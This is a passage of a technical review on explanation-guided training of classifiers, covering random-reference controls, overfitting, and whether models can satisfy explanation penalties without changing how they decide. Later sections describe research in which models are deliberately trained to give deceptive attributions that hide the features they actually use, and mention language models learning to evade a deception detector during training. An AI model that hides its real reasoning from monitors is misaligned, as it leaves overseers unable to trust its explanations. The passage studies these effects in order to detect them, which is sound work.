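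Although the totals were equal, SCR scored 48.0% with real references and 45.1% with random ones on questions that need neither a number nor yes or no. The baseline scored 47.2% on these questions. The random version made up the difference by answering more yes/no questions correctly. The content of the references may therefore have helped slightly on the questions that are hardest to guess.

The experiment is also weak evidence about methods that change explanations more strongly. With real references, HINT raised the rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and the human scores only from 0.01 to 0.10. The region that influenced the model most was not among the three most relevant ones for 70% of correct answers with HINT and 80% with SCR. These two methods barely taught the model which regions to rely on, so their results could not show whether relying on the right regions helps.

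### Objectives that do depend on the reference

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, replied with a method that fails when the references are random. Its input is a set of detected objects, and the reference gives each object an importance score. Suppose the question is "What colour is the cube?" and the picture shows a red cube among other shapes. Besides the ordinary loss, VisFIS has four objectives:

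1. **Sufficiency.** The model should still answer "red" when training hides everything except the cube.
2. **Uncertainty.** When training hides the cube, the model should spread its probability evenly over all answers.
3. **Invariance.** The model's attribution to the other objects should be zero.
4. **Alignment.** The model's attributions should be proportional to the human scores, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

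Training hides an object by replacing all its features with −1. The first two objectives use the reference explanations to alter the input, and only the last two are explanation penalties.

The main tests used UpDn, the model that Shrestha and colleagues had used, and one test used LXMERT, a stronger, pretrained model. The datasets were CLEVR-XAI (computer-generated scenes with exact references), GQA (photographs with references from labelled objects) and VQA-HAT (photographs with references from people, who uncovered the parts of a blurred image they needed). Ying and colleagues grouped the questions by their opening words and divided each group unevenly, so that different answers were common in the out-of-distribution test than in training. The table shows accuracy on that test. "Random hiding" is an unguided baseline that hides a new random selection of objects each time.

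| Data and model | Labels only (%) | Random hiding (%) | VisFIS (%) | VisFIS, random references (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI, UpDn | 36.8 | 39.1 | 43.8 | 33.3 |
| GQA, UpDn | 31.8 | 31.7 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| VQA-HAT, UpDn | 28.8 | 29.3 | 31.2 | 27.5 |
| CLEVR-XAI, LXMERT | 73.8 | 73.5 | 74.8 | 71.8 |

VisFIS beat the better unguided baseline by 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI with UpDn, and by 1.1 to 3.1 points in the other three cases. It also improved in-distribution accuracy by 0.5 to 3.0 points. With random references, it did worse than training on labels alone in all four cases. HINT and SCR did not reliably beat the unguided baselines here, which agrees with the earlier finding.

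The 4.7-point gain is probably somewhat high. When Ying and colleagues split the CLEVR-XAI questions in three other ways, VisFIS beat training on labels alone by 2.4 to 3.4 points, compared with 7.0 points on the original split.

They also randomised the reference for one objective at a time, leaving the other three correct:

| Objective with a random reference | Out-of-distribution accuracy, CLEVR-XAI (%) |
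|---|---|
| None | 43.8 |
| Sufficiency | 36.7 |
| Uncertainty | 41.9 |
| Alignment | 39.6 |
| Invariance | 44.2 |

The invariance objective, the closest to Ross and colleagues' penalty, worked just as well with random references. The sufficiency objective, which acts on the input instead of the explanation, depended most on having real references. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, by Dembinsky and colleagues, reports a similar pattern for image classifiers. Using human references to alter the training images raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points, compared with at most 1.6 for penalties on attributions.

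Some of the drops in accuracy in the table occur because the random references harm training. If the cube is always hidden and the model is still trained to answer "red", it has to learn to guess from the question. Random hiding avoids this by choosing new objects each time, so it is a fairer control. Used alone, the sufficiency objective raised accuracy from 36.8% to 40.9% with real references and to 39.1% with random hiding, so more than half of the gain did not require reference explanations.

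The same applies to alignment. With only the sufficiency and uncertainty objectives, accuracy was 41.5%. Adding the other two objectives with correct references raised it to 43.8%, but when the alignment reference was random, accuracy fell to 39.6%. So about half of the 4.2-point difference between correct and random alignment comes from the random reference lowering accuracy below 41.5%. The rest is a gain over 41.5%, which still supports the claim that content matters.

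A method could gain accuracy on this test without making the model rely on the objects relevant to the question. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, checked whether correct answers depended on those objects. On a larger version of the GQA test, UpDn answered 44.6% of the out-of-distribution questions correctly, but two thirds of those correct answers did not depend on the relevant objects.

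Reich and Schultz built a stricter test by changing the relevant object but not the question. For example, they changed a cat into a dog in the image description given to the model, so the correct answer changed too. UpDn scored only 16.3%, and it gave few of its correct answers without using the relevant object. Training it on descriptions with accurate information about the relevant objects raised its score to 64.4%, without any explanation penalty.

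### Random words instead of human highlights

For text, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, ran the most extensive random-reference control. They fine-tuned BERT and DeBERTa, two transformer language models, to classify film reviews, hate speech and opinions on political topics. The penalty compared the attention weights in the model's last layer with one of these references:

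- the words that annotators had highlighted as reasons for the label;
- the same number of random words, chosen from the unhighlighted ones where possible;
- an even spread of attention over all the words.

They tried five ways to score the mismatch for the first two references, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The table shows BERT's F1 after training on film reviews, averaged over the five scoring methods. Yelp contains reviews of local businesses, so it tests the model on a new kind of text.

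| Training reviews | Film: unguided | Film: highlights | Film: random words | Yelp: unguided | Yelp: highlights | Yelp: random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 1,472 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

With 500 reviews, highlights raised F1 on Yelp by 0.23 and random words raised it by 0.21. With all 1,472 reviews, neither made much difference. Spreading attention evenly did about as well as no guidance.

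Part of the gain on small datasets may come from unstable baselines. With 500 film reviews, unguided BERT's F1 had a spread of 0.16 between runs, so some runs evidently went badly. For 100 short film-review snippets from another dataset, tuning also gave the unguided model a learning rate at least 200 times smaller than that of any penalised model. A model can hardly learn anything at that rate, so any penalty would look good by comparison.

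To find out why random words help, Herrewijnen and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training texts, so that a model could reduce its training loss only by memorising. Without the penalty, BERT began to overfit after about 100 steps and DeBERTa after about 70. The penalised models did not, and their loss curves looked much the same with highlights as with random words. They conclude that the penalty mostly acts as noise that slows overfitting. The experiment clearly shows that the penalty slows overfitting, but the reason could also be that it gives the model a second goal that competes with the labels. Herrewijnen and colleagues did not compare the penalties with plain noise or a lower learning rate.

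The SHAP explanations also suggest that the highlights had little effect on how the models made predictions. On the snippets, with 500 training examples, a squared-error penalty raised the agreement between BERT's attention and the highlights from 0.42 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement between its SHAP values and the highlights rose only from 0.60 to 0.63, and using random words in place of the highlights in training gave 0.61.

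Highlights did have an advantage when the training data contained a strong shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and, in some of them, ended sentences with exclamation marks if the review was positive and question marks if it was negative. They then tested the models on unaltered reviews and on reviews with the cue reversed. The table shows BERT's F1 with the squared-error penalty.

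| Altered training reviews | Unaltered: unguided | Unaltered: highlights | Unaltered: random words | Reversed: unguided | Reversed: highlights | Reversed: random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 75% | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With 75% of the reviews altered, highlights raised F1 on unaltered reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, while random words hardly helped. But the guided model got almost every review wrong when the cue was reversed. It seems to have learned from the highlights to use a review's words when the cue was absent, while still following the cue when it was present.

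The random words never included the altered punctuation, so both references drew attention away from the shortcut. Only the highlights also drew it towards useful words, which probably explains their advantage. With three of the other four mismatch scores, highlights also gave better results than random words on unaltered reviews at 75%, by 0.05 to 0.35. The fourth, a ranking loss, gave 0.76 with highlights and 0.77 with random words.

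DeBERTa relied less on the punctuation in the first place. With 75% of the reviews altered and an absolute-error penalty, its F1 on reversed reviews was 0.37 with highlights, 0.20 with random words and 0.05 without guidance. On unaltered reviews, its F1 was 0.94 with highlights and 0.93 with random words. The reliability of these differences is hard to judge because the spreads listed for unaltered reviews are always identical to those for reviews with the original cue, which looks like a copying error.

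*Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar control for written explanations. It fine-tuned Mistral, a language model, to rate conversations and explain its ratings. Replacing the explanations with random words still gave better results than training without explanations, but real explanations worked best. Random words from explanations of the same rating did better than random words from all explanations. So some of the benefit comes from which words go with which rating, even when the words don't form sentences.

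### Why noise and small gradients help by themselves

Suppose two patients have almost the same lung cloudiness, 0.50 and 0.51, but one is labelled 0 and the other 1, perhaps by mistake. The output of a model that fits both labels has to rise by 1 over a distance of 0.01, a slope of about 100. Such a slope is unlikely to be right for new patients. If training adds random noise of about 0.05 to the cloudiness each time, the model can't distinguish the two patients, and its best output is about 0.5 for both.

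Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that small input noise has the same effect as a penalty on input gradients. For a model trained on squared error, with independent noise of variance v on every feature, the best model is the one that minimises

average squared error + v × average of (sum of squared input gradients)

The derivation approximates the model's output near each input by its slope and curvature. The slope gives the penalty above, and the curvature gives a second term multiplied by the difference between the prediction and the label. At the best solution, the prediction equals the average label for that input, so these differences average to zero and the second term disappears.

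The penalty of Ross and colleagues has almost the same form, except that a mask selects which gradients to penalise. If the masks are random and each covers half the features, the penalty is on average half the unmasked one. A random reference therefore still shrinks every feature's gradients, which can help by itself.

Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, used a gradient penalty without any masks to improve generalisation, 25 years before Ross and colleagues. They reasoned that small changes to an input should not change the output. The reference-free gradient penalty in the VLCS tests works in the same way.

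Shrinking every gradient does not remove a shortcut, however. In the earlier two-feature model, with coefficients w1 for the lungs and w2 for the hospital mark, noise makes the expected loss exactly

(w1 + w2 − 1)² + v × (w1² + w2²)

The minimum is at w1 = w2 = 1 / (2 + v). For v = 0.5, both coefficients shrink from 0.5 to 0.4. A random mask that covers one of the two features for each patient gives the same result if λ = 2v. The model still gives the mark as much weight as the lungs, whereas a correct mask would remove the mark from the model. This fits the text experiments, where random words reduced overfitting but did little to reduce reliance on the planted punctuation.

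The penalty of Ross and colleagues also affects confident predictions strongly, whereas small noise hardly affects them. With cross-entropy, Bishop's penalty multiplies the squared gradient of the score by p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. For the sick patient with p = 0.988 and a coefficient of 3 for the mark, this gives 9 × 0.012 = 0.11, compared with 8.6 for the penalty of Ross and colleagues.

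Bishop's result doesn't directly cover penalties on attention. It assumes new noise each time the model sees an example, whereas a fixed set of random words is the same wrong target every time. The shuffled labels support noise as a plausible explanation for the gains from these penalties, but Bishop's result doesn't prove it.

### What a convincing study needs

These experiments suggest the following controls:

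1. **Random references that resemble the real ones.** They should have the same size and number. If real references tend to be in typical places, as boxes on chest X-rays are, researchers should also swap them between examples. A gain that survives the swap comes from the typical place, not from the details of each image.
2. **The same system without the reference.** It should have the same size, sampling and amount of training. Without this version, a random reference that does damage can make a real one look better than it is.
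3. **Simple alternatives.** These include input noise, an unmasked gradient penalty, stronger L2 regularisation and early stopping. For loss weights, the equivalent is a weight based on predicted probabilities, which Huawei Sun and colleagues did test.
4. **Equal tuning.** Every version, including the unguided and random ones, should get the same number of attempts at finding good settings, and none should use the test data to choose them.
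5. **Repeated runs and several divisions of the data.** The VisFIS results show how much a gain can depend on which questions end up in the test.
6. **Results on familiar data and for separate kinds of example.** Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy as well, because a model that looks at the right regions should not need to get much worse on its training data. This is a useful warning sign, but not proof of failure, since giving up a shortcut that works in training can also lower accuracy there.
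7. **A test that requires the relevant features.** One way is to change the relevant object and check that the answer changes with it, as Reich and Schultz did. Another is to use generated images, for which exact references are available for every example.

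## Can a model pass the explanation test without changing how it decides?

An explanation penalty trains a model to produce better attributions under one attribution method, but the model can sometimes lower the penalty without changing the evidence it uses. Herrewijnen and colleagues saw signs of this when a penalty greatly changed BERT's attention but barely changed its SHAP values. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) studied the problem systematically in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* by checking guided models with attribution methods not used in training.

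### Better explanations in the top layer only

Ferreira and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer to tell positive from negative sentences in SST-2, a set of 6,920 training sentences from film reviews. The reference was a set of highlighted words, chosen by a heuristic algorithm. The explanation penalty was λ times the average absolute difference between the model's attributions and the highlights. They trained each version 15 times, using one of three guided attribution methods:

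- **Top-layer attention** uses the attention weights in the last layer, at the position from which the model reads its answer.
- **Attention rollout** combines the attention weights of all the layers to trace how much of each word reaches that position.
- **Input times gradient** multiplies each word's input values by the gradient of the output.

They also checked with ALTI and DecompX, two methods that are too slow to use in training. Both account for the attention weights and the size of the vectors that attention mixes. DecompX also follows each word's contribution through the other parts of every layer and, in one version, through the classification head that produces the final answer. On the unguided model, these methods did best at finding the words that mattered, judged by how the prediction changed when the top-scoring words were removed or when only those words were kept.

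The table shows how well the attributions agree with the highlights on SST-2 validation sentences. The score is the percentage chance that a highlighted word ranks above an unhighlighted one, so random attributions would score 50.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Penalty on top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 |
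| Penalty on rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| Penalty on input × gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

The penalty on top-layer attention raised that layer's attention agreement from 36 to 79, but the score from DecompX with the classification head stayed the same. Attention agreement also changed little in the lower layers. It rose from 37 to 45 in the layer just below the top and stayed at 37 in the first layer.

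The model still did slightly better on new kinds of text. With the attention penalty, F1 rose from 91.0 to 93.1 on Movies (full-length film reviews), from 94.4 to 95.1 on Yelp, from 91.2 to 91.9 on IMDB and from 83.9 to 84.1 on Amazon reviews. The gain on Movies is about 1.6 standard errors, because the unguided runs had a spread of 4.4 points and the guided ones 2.4. Much of the gain came from fewer runs doing badly on new text. This could be a general regularising effect of the penalty, but Ferreira and colleagues did not test that by training with random references.

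### How the real computation escapes the penalty

Suppose the review is "Hanks is wonderful", and the model relies mostly on the actor's name. Let h be the evidence it has learned to take from "Hanks" and w the evidence from "wonderful". Its score is

0.9h + 0.1w

If the lower layers leave the words separate, the top layer must put 0.9 of its attention on "Hanks" and 0.1 on "wonderful". The highlight covers only "wonderful", so the penalty is large.

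If a lower layer mixes the two words and stores 0.9h + 0.1w at the position of "wonderful", the top layer can put all its attention on that position and get the same score. Its attention then matches the highlight perfectly, but the actor's name still determines the answer.

Rollout would detect this because it multiplies the attention weights along the path. In its simplest form, it gives "Hanks" a score of 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. To lower that score, training has to change what the lower layers mix.

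In a real transformer, the lower layers mix the representations of different words, so by the last layer each position contains information from much of the sentence. The top layer can therefore often read the same information from a different position. This is consistent with the lower layers changing only slightly.

### Forcing the whole model to agree

The penalties on rollout and input-times-gradient attributions had little effect even on those attributions. Ferreira and colleagues tried λ between 0.6 and 1.4 and kept the setting with the lowest label loss on validation data, which favours models that fit the labels at the expense of the explanations. With the rollout penalty, the mismatch was 0.064, compared with 0.032 for a model trained only to match the highlights.

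In a second experiment, they first trained models on the explanations alone to find out how low the mismatch could go. They then trained classifiers to minimise the label loss while keeping the mismatch below a limit close to that minimum. They enforced the limit by adjusting the strength of the penalty during training.

| Guided method, mismatch forced low | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX with head |
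|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 |
| Rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 |
| Input × gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 |

Guiding top-layer attention did not raise the score from DecompX. Guiding attention rollout raised agreement under every method and in every layer that Ferreira and colleagues list. Guiding input times gradient also raised all the scores, though the score from DecompX with the classification head rose by less than 3 points.

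These broader changes came with worse classification, as the F1 scores show:

| Training | SST-2 test | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Ordinary penalty, attention | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Ordinary penalty, rollout | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Ordinary penalty, input × gradient | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
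| Forced, attention | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Forced, rollout | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Forced, input × gradient | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

With rollout, F1 fell by 3.3 points on SST-2 and by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the other datasets, so the constraint made the classifier worse in general, not especially on new text. With input times gradient, F1 fell by 2.8 points on SST-2 but by 15.2 on Movies. The spread between runs on Movies was also about 15 points, so some runs must have failed badly.

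### Does the conclusion cover moderate penalties and other tasks?

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how much explanation penalties make a classifier rely on the highlighted words. They add that stronger reliance on those words does not seem to cause the improved results on new text. The first claim is well supported for top-layer attention. The second has less support because the experiments leave out the middle of the range.

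The ordinary rollout penalty raised rollout agreement from 27.9 to 28.7, and the forced version raised it to 89.1. These results don't show how a model with an agreement of 50 or 60 would do on Yelp. Ferreira and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 100, with five runs each, and found that the label loss rose as the mismatch fell, but they report this only for SST-2 validation sentences. They leave open how much agreement is desirable.

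The reference may also have been too strict. For rollout, it gives every highlighted word an equal share of the attribution and every other word zero. If the highlight in "hardly funny" covered only "funny", a model that matched it perfectly would ignore "hardly" and misclassify the review. The lower F1 scores could therefore come from this strict target, and a looser one that still favoured sensible words might lower F1 less.

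Ferreira and colleagues studied only sentiment classification with one pretrained model, but they think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently. Some earlier results differ, however. Penalties on planted patches restored accuracy on digits when the patches changed, so those networks had stopped relying on the patches. In VisFIS, correct references helped, while random ones did harm. Those tests had a strong shortcut or bias to correct, whereas the unguided sentiment model already scored 94.4 on Yelp and had little room to improve.

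### Changing explanations on purpose

Other researchers have deliberately trained models to give misleading explanations. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned three networks that classify ImageNet photographs. They used an ordinary explanation penalty with a wrong reference, which in one version marked the frame around the edge of every picture.

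With this reference, ResNet50's Grad-CAM heatmaps moved to the frame on 97.3% of 10,000 test images, by the researchers' criterion, while accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.2%. Across all the networks and kinds of manipulation, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 points. Some manipulations failed. Swapping the heatmaps for an elephant and a fire engine worked well on one network but hardly at all on DenseNet121.

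The manipulation did not always carry over to other attribution methods. When training moved ResNet50's Grad-CAM heatmaps to the frame, the layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) heatmaps also moved there for only 0.8% of images. When training targeted LRP instead, the Grad-CAM heatmaps also moved for 42.1%.

Heo, Joo and Moon altered pixels in test images to check whether a DenseNet121 manipulated to produce different heatmaps had also changed which image regions it used. They found that it still used the old regions. Altering the regions ranked highest in the original heatmap weakened its predictions almost as much as it had in the original network. Altering those ranked highest in the new heatmap weakened them less than altering pixels at random.

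Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, did the same with text. They chose words that a model needed and penalised attention to them:

penalty = −λ × log(1 − total attention on the chosen words)

The table shows results for BERT with λ = 0.1 and attention averaged over the model's heads. The last column gives the accuracy of models trained without the chosen words.

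| Task | Chosen words | Attention on them (%) | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy without them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or other physician | Gender words | 13.9 → 0.01 | 97.2 → 97.2 | 95.0 |
| Gender of a person in a biography | Gender words | 80.8 → below 0.001 | 100 → 99.9 | 72.8 |
| Sentiment of a review followed by an unrelated sentence | The whole review | 59.0 → below 0.01 | 90.8 → 90.9 | 50.4 |
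| Admission to graduate school | Rank and percentile | 2.6 → below 0.1 | 74.7 → 76.2 | 68.2 |

The sentiment result is the clearest. Judging by its attention, BERT ignored the review and read only an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, yet it was right about 91% of the time. Smaller models could not always stay accurate while their attention pointed away from the review. On the same task, a recurrent network, which reads words in sequence, fell from 76.9% to 60.6% accuracy.

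Pruthi and colleagues also trained a recurrent network to identify gender, then set its attention on gender words to zero. Accuracy stayed above 99%, so neighbouring positions must have carried the information. The same change reduced accuracy to about 50% in a simpler model that could not pass information between words. Training had enlarged that model's vectors for the gender words, which made up for their low attention. An attention weight of 0.01 on a vector 100 times as large contributes as much as a weight of 1 on the original vector.

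Three graduate students did not notice the manipulation. They looked at 50 examples with the attention highlighted and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said yes for 66% of the examples from the ordinary model and for none from the manipulated one, although both models used gender.

### Why the same predictions allow different explanations

Training data usually leave many properties of a model undetermined. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate this with a bank that discriminates by gender. It scores loan applicants by

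0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank then adds the applicant's taxes as a third feature. Everyone pays 40% of their income in tax, so 0.4 × income − taxes is always zero. Adding 1,000 times this quantity gives

0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income − 1,000 × taxes

Every real applicant gets the same score as before. But the input gradients are now 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000, so gender looks unimportant.

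The general result applies when the data lie on a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the input. For example, photographs may have thousands of pixels but vary in only a limited number of ways. Predictions on the data determine the gradient along this surface but not at right angles to it. Anders and colleagues prove that, if the surface has d dimensions and the input has D, some other model makes identical predictions on the surface while its gradients match any chosen target with a mean squared error of at most d/D (after rescaling). For d = 10 and D = 1,000, this bound is 0.01.

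The proof shows only that such a model exists, but the researchers also trained image classifiers whose explanations took the shape of the number 42. The classifiers' accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single manipulated model gave misleading explanations under three methods: input gradients, input times gradient, and integrated gradients.

As a remedy, they also propose removing the part of an explanation that points away from the data. For the bank, this gives about 0.9 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes in both models, so the discrimination becomes visible again. The remedy is harder to apply to images because someone has to estimate the surface first, which took about 48 hours on four GPUs for CIFAR-10.

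An explanation penalty meant to change how a model decides has the same form as these manipulations and can have the same result. If the model needs a shortcut to fit the labels, removing the shortcut raises the label loss, while changing only the explanation may not. Training is more likely to remove the shortcut when another feature fits the labels equally well and the attribution method leaves few ways to lower the penalty while still using the shortcut. The earlier analysis of gradient penalties similarly found that a gradient can be zero at every training point while the output still depends on the feature.

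### Checks that played no part in training

Researchers should check a guided model with behavioural tests and attribution methods that they did not use to train it, and these attribution methods should work differently from the guided one. Input gradients would be a poor check on integrated gradients, since one manipulation can mislead both. ALTI is a weak check on attention because it is calculated partly from attention weights. When Ferreira and colleagues forced top-layer attention to match the highlights, ALTI's agreement with the highlights rose from 59.0 to 68.3, while the agreement of DecompX, computed with the classification head, fell slightly.

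A small change in what the explanation measures can expose a problem that the original measure misses. Piland and colleagues trained classifiers with a false reference that marked the edges of the image, and most of the heatmaps for the correct class moved there. In their examples, the difference between the two classes' heatmaps still highlighted the chest in an ordinary X-ray and the area around the eyes in a face. They showed only a few images from one model per task, so the examples don't establish how reliable this check is. Researchers who train on that difference need another check.

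Behavioural tests are stronger evidence because they measure the predictions themselves. In the bank example, changing only an applicant's gender moves the score by 1.8 in both versions of the model, whatever the explanations show. For X-rays, researchers could repeat the marker swap by DeGrave and colleagues before and after guidance. If the swap changes the predictions as much after guidance as before, the penalty has corrected the heatmap but the model still relies on the markers. Such edits should be realistic, because a model may react to an obviously altered image for other reasons.

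Ferreira and colleagues measured performance on new datasets, but they did not edit the words in a review to see which ones the guided models relied on. Their evidence about reliance therefore depends on methods such as DecompX remaining faithful after guidance, and they checked faithfulness only on the unguided model.

Researchers should also not use the checks to select a model. If they train 50 versions and keep the one that scores best under DecompX, that score is no longer independent evidence.

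The same question arises for language models trained on signals from probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, found that probes mostly stayed accurate after such training, but they tested only one small model, with one run per method. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, also found that their probes remained useful, but warned that this could change with more training. In the coding tasks of *The Obfuscation Atlas*, some models stayed honest when trained against a deception detector, while others learned to evade it.

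## Does explanation agreement predict generalisation?

Guided training can raise accuracy on new data even if agreement doesn't predict which guided model is most accurate. Suppose a penalty raises every model's accuracy from 70% to 75% by slowing overfitting, and raises agreement from 0.3 to between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the penalty's strength. Guided models then beat unguided ones, but a guided model with an agreement of 0.8 is no more accurate than one with 0.4. A hospital choosing between several trained classifiers needs to know whether the one with the highest agreement will also be the most accurate on its patients.

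Some earlier results suggest that explanation agreement may not predict generalisation. In SHAP-Backprop, the two most accurate versions agreed less with the expert's graph than the unweighted model did. When Ferreira and colleagues forced attention rollout to match highlighted words, F1 fell on every dataset. But a handful of models is too few to establish whether there is a general relationship.

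### Crosses, enlarged hearts and pneumonia

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested the relationship directly. They started out assuming that heatmaps can show whether a model has learned the wrong features, and changed their minds because of the results. They trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, in six ways:

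- Ordinary training uses only the labels.
- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the reference region, so the network can learn only from what is inside. At test time it sees the whole image.
- Activation matching, which they call ActDiff, runs both the whole image and the shuffled version through the network. It adds λ × (distance between the two sets of internal features) to the loss. If the features are identical, the background has no effect on the prediction.
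- Adversarial matching has the same aim. A second network tries to tell from the features whether the image was shuffled, and the first network learns to prevent this.
- GradMask is an explanation penalty on the input gradients outside the region. It uses the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores.
- The last method is the penalty of Ross and colleagues, which uses log probabilities instead.

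Agreement is the intersection over union of the reference region and the same number of pixels with the highest attribution. If two regions of equal size share a fraction f of their area, this score is f / (2 − f). A score of 0.42 means that the highest-attribution pixels cover about 59% of the reference region, and 0.05 means about 10%. The measurement was repeated with input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, which hides one part of the image at a time and records how much the output changes.

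In the first task, which was synthetic, the network had to tell whether an image contained one cross or two, with only 500 training images. In the training images, a small box also revealed the answer, appearing in the bottom right corner if there were two crosses and the bottom left if there was one. In the validation and test images, the box was on the opposite side. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0, so the network ranked every pair of images the wrong way round. Masked training and activation matching solved the task. The two gradient penalties stopped the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best accuracy. Across all the runs, models with higher agreement also had higher AUC, except that the masked networks generalised even though their heatmaps still highlighted the box.

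The other two tasks used real chest X-rays:

- **Enlarged hearts.** The images came from two collections, PadChest and NIH. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest and 90% of the healthy ones from NIH. The validation and test data reversed this. The reference region was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the two collections differ.
- **Pneumonia.** The images showed patients X-rayed either from the front or from the back. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases had one view, and in the validation and test data, 90% had the other. The reference regions were boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

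Each task also had a version in which the disease was unrelated to the source or view. The table shows the test AUC followed by the agreement of the integrated gradients, averaged over 10 runs.

| Training | Hearts, link reversed | Hearts, no link | Pneumonia, link reversed | Pneumonia, no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.20 / 0.05 | 0.76 / 0.10 |
| Masked images | 0.77 / 0.38 | 0.90 / 0.39 | 0.56 / 0.08 | 0.50 / 0.08 |
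| Activation matching | 0.73 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.68 / 0.02 | 0.60 / 0.05 |
| Adversarial matching | 0.68 / 0.32 | 0.92 / 0.40 | 0.62 / 0.05 | 0.65 / 0.04 |
| GradMask | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.94 / 0.48 | 0.49 / 0.08 | 0.75 / 0.11 |
| Ross and colleagues | 0.57 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.21 / 0.05 | 0.75 / 0.10 |

Several methods improved AUC when the link was reversed, but when there was no link, none of them raised it by more than 0.01 and some lowered it substantially.

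Agreement and AUC often changed differently. On pneumonia with the link reversed, activation matching raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while agreement fell from 0.05 to 0.02. Agreement also fell with the other two attribution methods, although one passage in the paper describes a slight rise. On hearts with no link, GradMask raised agreement from 0.42 to 0.48, but AUC had little room to improve and rose only from 0.93 to 0.94. On hearts with the link reversed, masked training gave the highest AUC but much lower agreement than activation matching or GradMask.

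Viviano and colleagues report no evidence of a relationship in the real data, though the averages in the table are slightly more favourable. Across the six methods, the correlation between agreement and AUC is about 0.5 for hearts with the link reversed and −0.1 for pneumonia. With only six points, a correlation would have to exceed 0.8 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship on the heart task is possible. With no link, the correlations are about 0.9 for hearts and 0.6 for pneumonia, partly because some methods trained badly and also had poor explanations, a problem that would already have been visible in their accuracy on familiar data.

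### How much the pneumonia result can show

The rise in AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 is the most striking evidence in the study, but its cause is unclear. In an appendix, Viviano and colleagues extended the hyperparameter search to much smaller values of λ. The value selected for this task was about 10⁻¹², and AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than 0.68. When there was no link between view and disease, an even smaller λ gave an AUC of 0.61, far below the 0.76 from ordinary training.

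They suspect that even a tiny penalty has a strong effect when the reference regions are small, but this is hard to believe for a term with a trillionth of the weight of the label loss. Two other differences from ordinary training may matter more. The learning rate was almost 600 times lower, and the network processed the shuffled images too, which can change the averages that batch normalisation uses at test time. If so, the result still shows that AUC can rise while agreement falls, but not that activation matching was the cause.

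The test of Ross and colleagues' penalty was also weak. For both tasks with a reversed link, the search selected the smallest λ allowed, 0.0001, so these networks were almost unguided.

The improvements also depended on the validation data. In the main experiments, the validation images had the same reversed link as the test images. This helped in choosing the settings and the stage of training to keep. In another appendix, the validation images had the same link as the training images, and λ was 1 for every method that uses it. On pneumonia, activation matching and ordinary training had mean test AUCs of 0.33 and 0.37 over five runs, although their validation AUCs were 0.83 and 0.92. On hearts, GradMask kept its advantage (0.74 against 0.64), and masked training did best with 0.78.

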